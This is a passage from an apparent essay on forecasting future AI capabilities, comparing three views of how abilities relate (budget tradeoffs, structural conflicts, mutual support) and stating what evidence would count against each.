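If the tradeoffs come from limited budgets, future systems should surpass us in many abilities at once as their developers spend more. A specialist with the same resources as a generalist would stay ahead at its own task, but a later generalist with more resources would overtake it. The remaining weaknesses should mostly be in areas that developers neglect. If growth in computing power or good data slowed, gains in one ability would increasingly require sacrifices in others.

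This forecast would be less credible if developers made a model and its training data ten times as large, kept the same mix of tasks and used the best available method, but still found that improving one ability reduced another by as much as before. Failing to improve on a task where the model already scores perfectly wouldn't count against the forecast, nor would failing to predict the weather a year ahead.

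If structural conflicts dominate, the best systems should have separate modes or parts, each far above human level at different things. A product could still look like a generalist if it switched between them quickly. It should do worst on tasks that need conflicting abilities at once, such as explaining a difficult proof while calming a frustrated student, and extra hardware alone shouldn't close that gap. Even so, both abilities could be well above human level at the same time, since people may fall well short of the best possible combination of the two.

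A single model would count against this forecast if it matched the best specialists in both abilities on such combined tasks while using one setting throughout. The test would have to rule out hidden switching between specialised parts.

If abilities mostly support each other, future systems should improve broadly, and generalists should often beat specialists even at the specialists' own tasks. Developers would then have a reason to build general systems even if their customers wanted only one ability. In the model, putting all 100 units into maths gives a maths score of 10, but moving 20 of them to charisma raises it to 11.2, the highest possible. Similarly, training a large model on both speech and text improved its performance on each.

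This forecast would be doubtful if models trained only on mathematics kept beating models trained on a mix of subjects at mathematics, with equal total resources and at every size. Positive correlations between test scores wouldn't show whether the forecast is right, so researchers would have to change the training mix and measure the effect.

Different pairs of abilities in the same system can have different relations among these three. Mathematics and programming might support each other, while mathematics and a rare language compete for space, and bluntness and tact might conflict. A forecaster should therefore consider each pair separately, and also estimate how far above human level performance on each task can go. Even if all abilities supported each other, a system could be thousands of times faster than us at proofs, moderately better at persuasion, and no better at predicting a coin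 toss.
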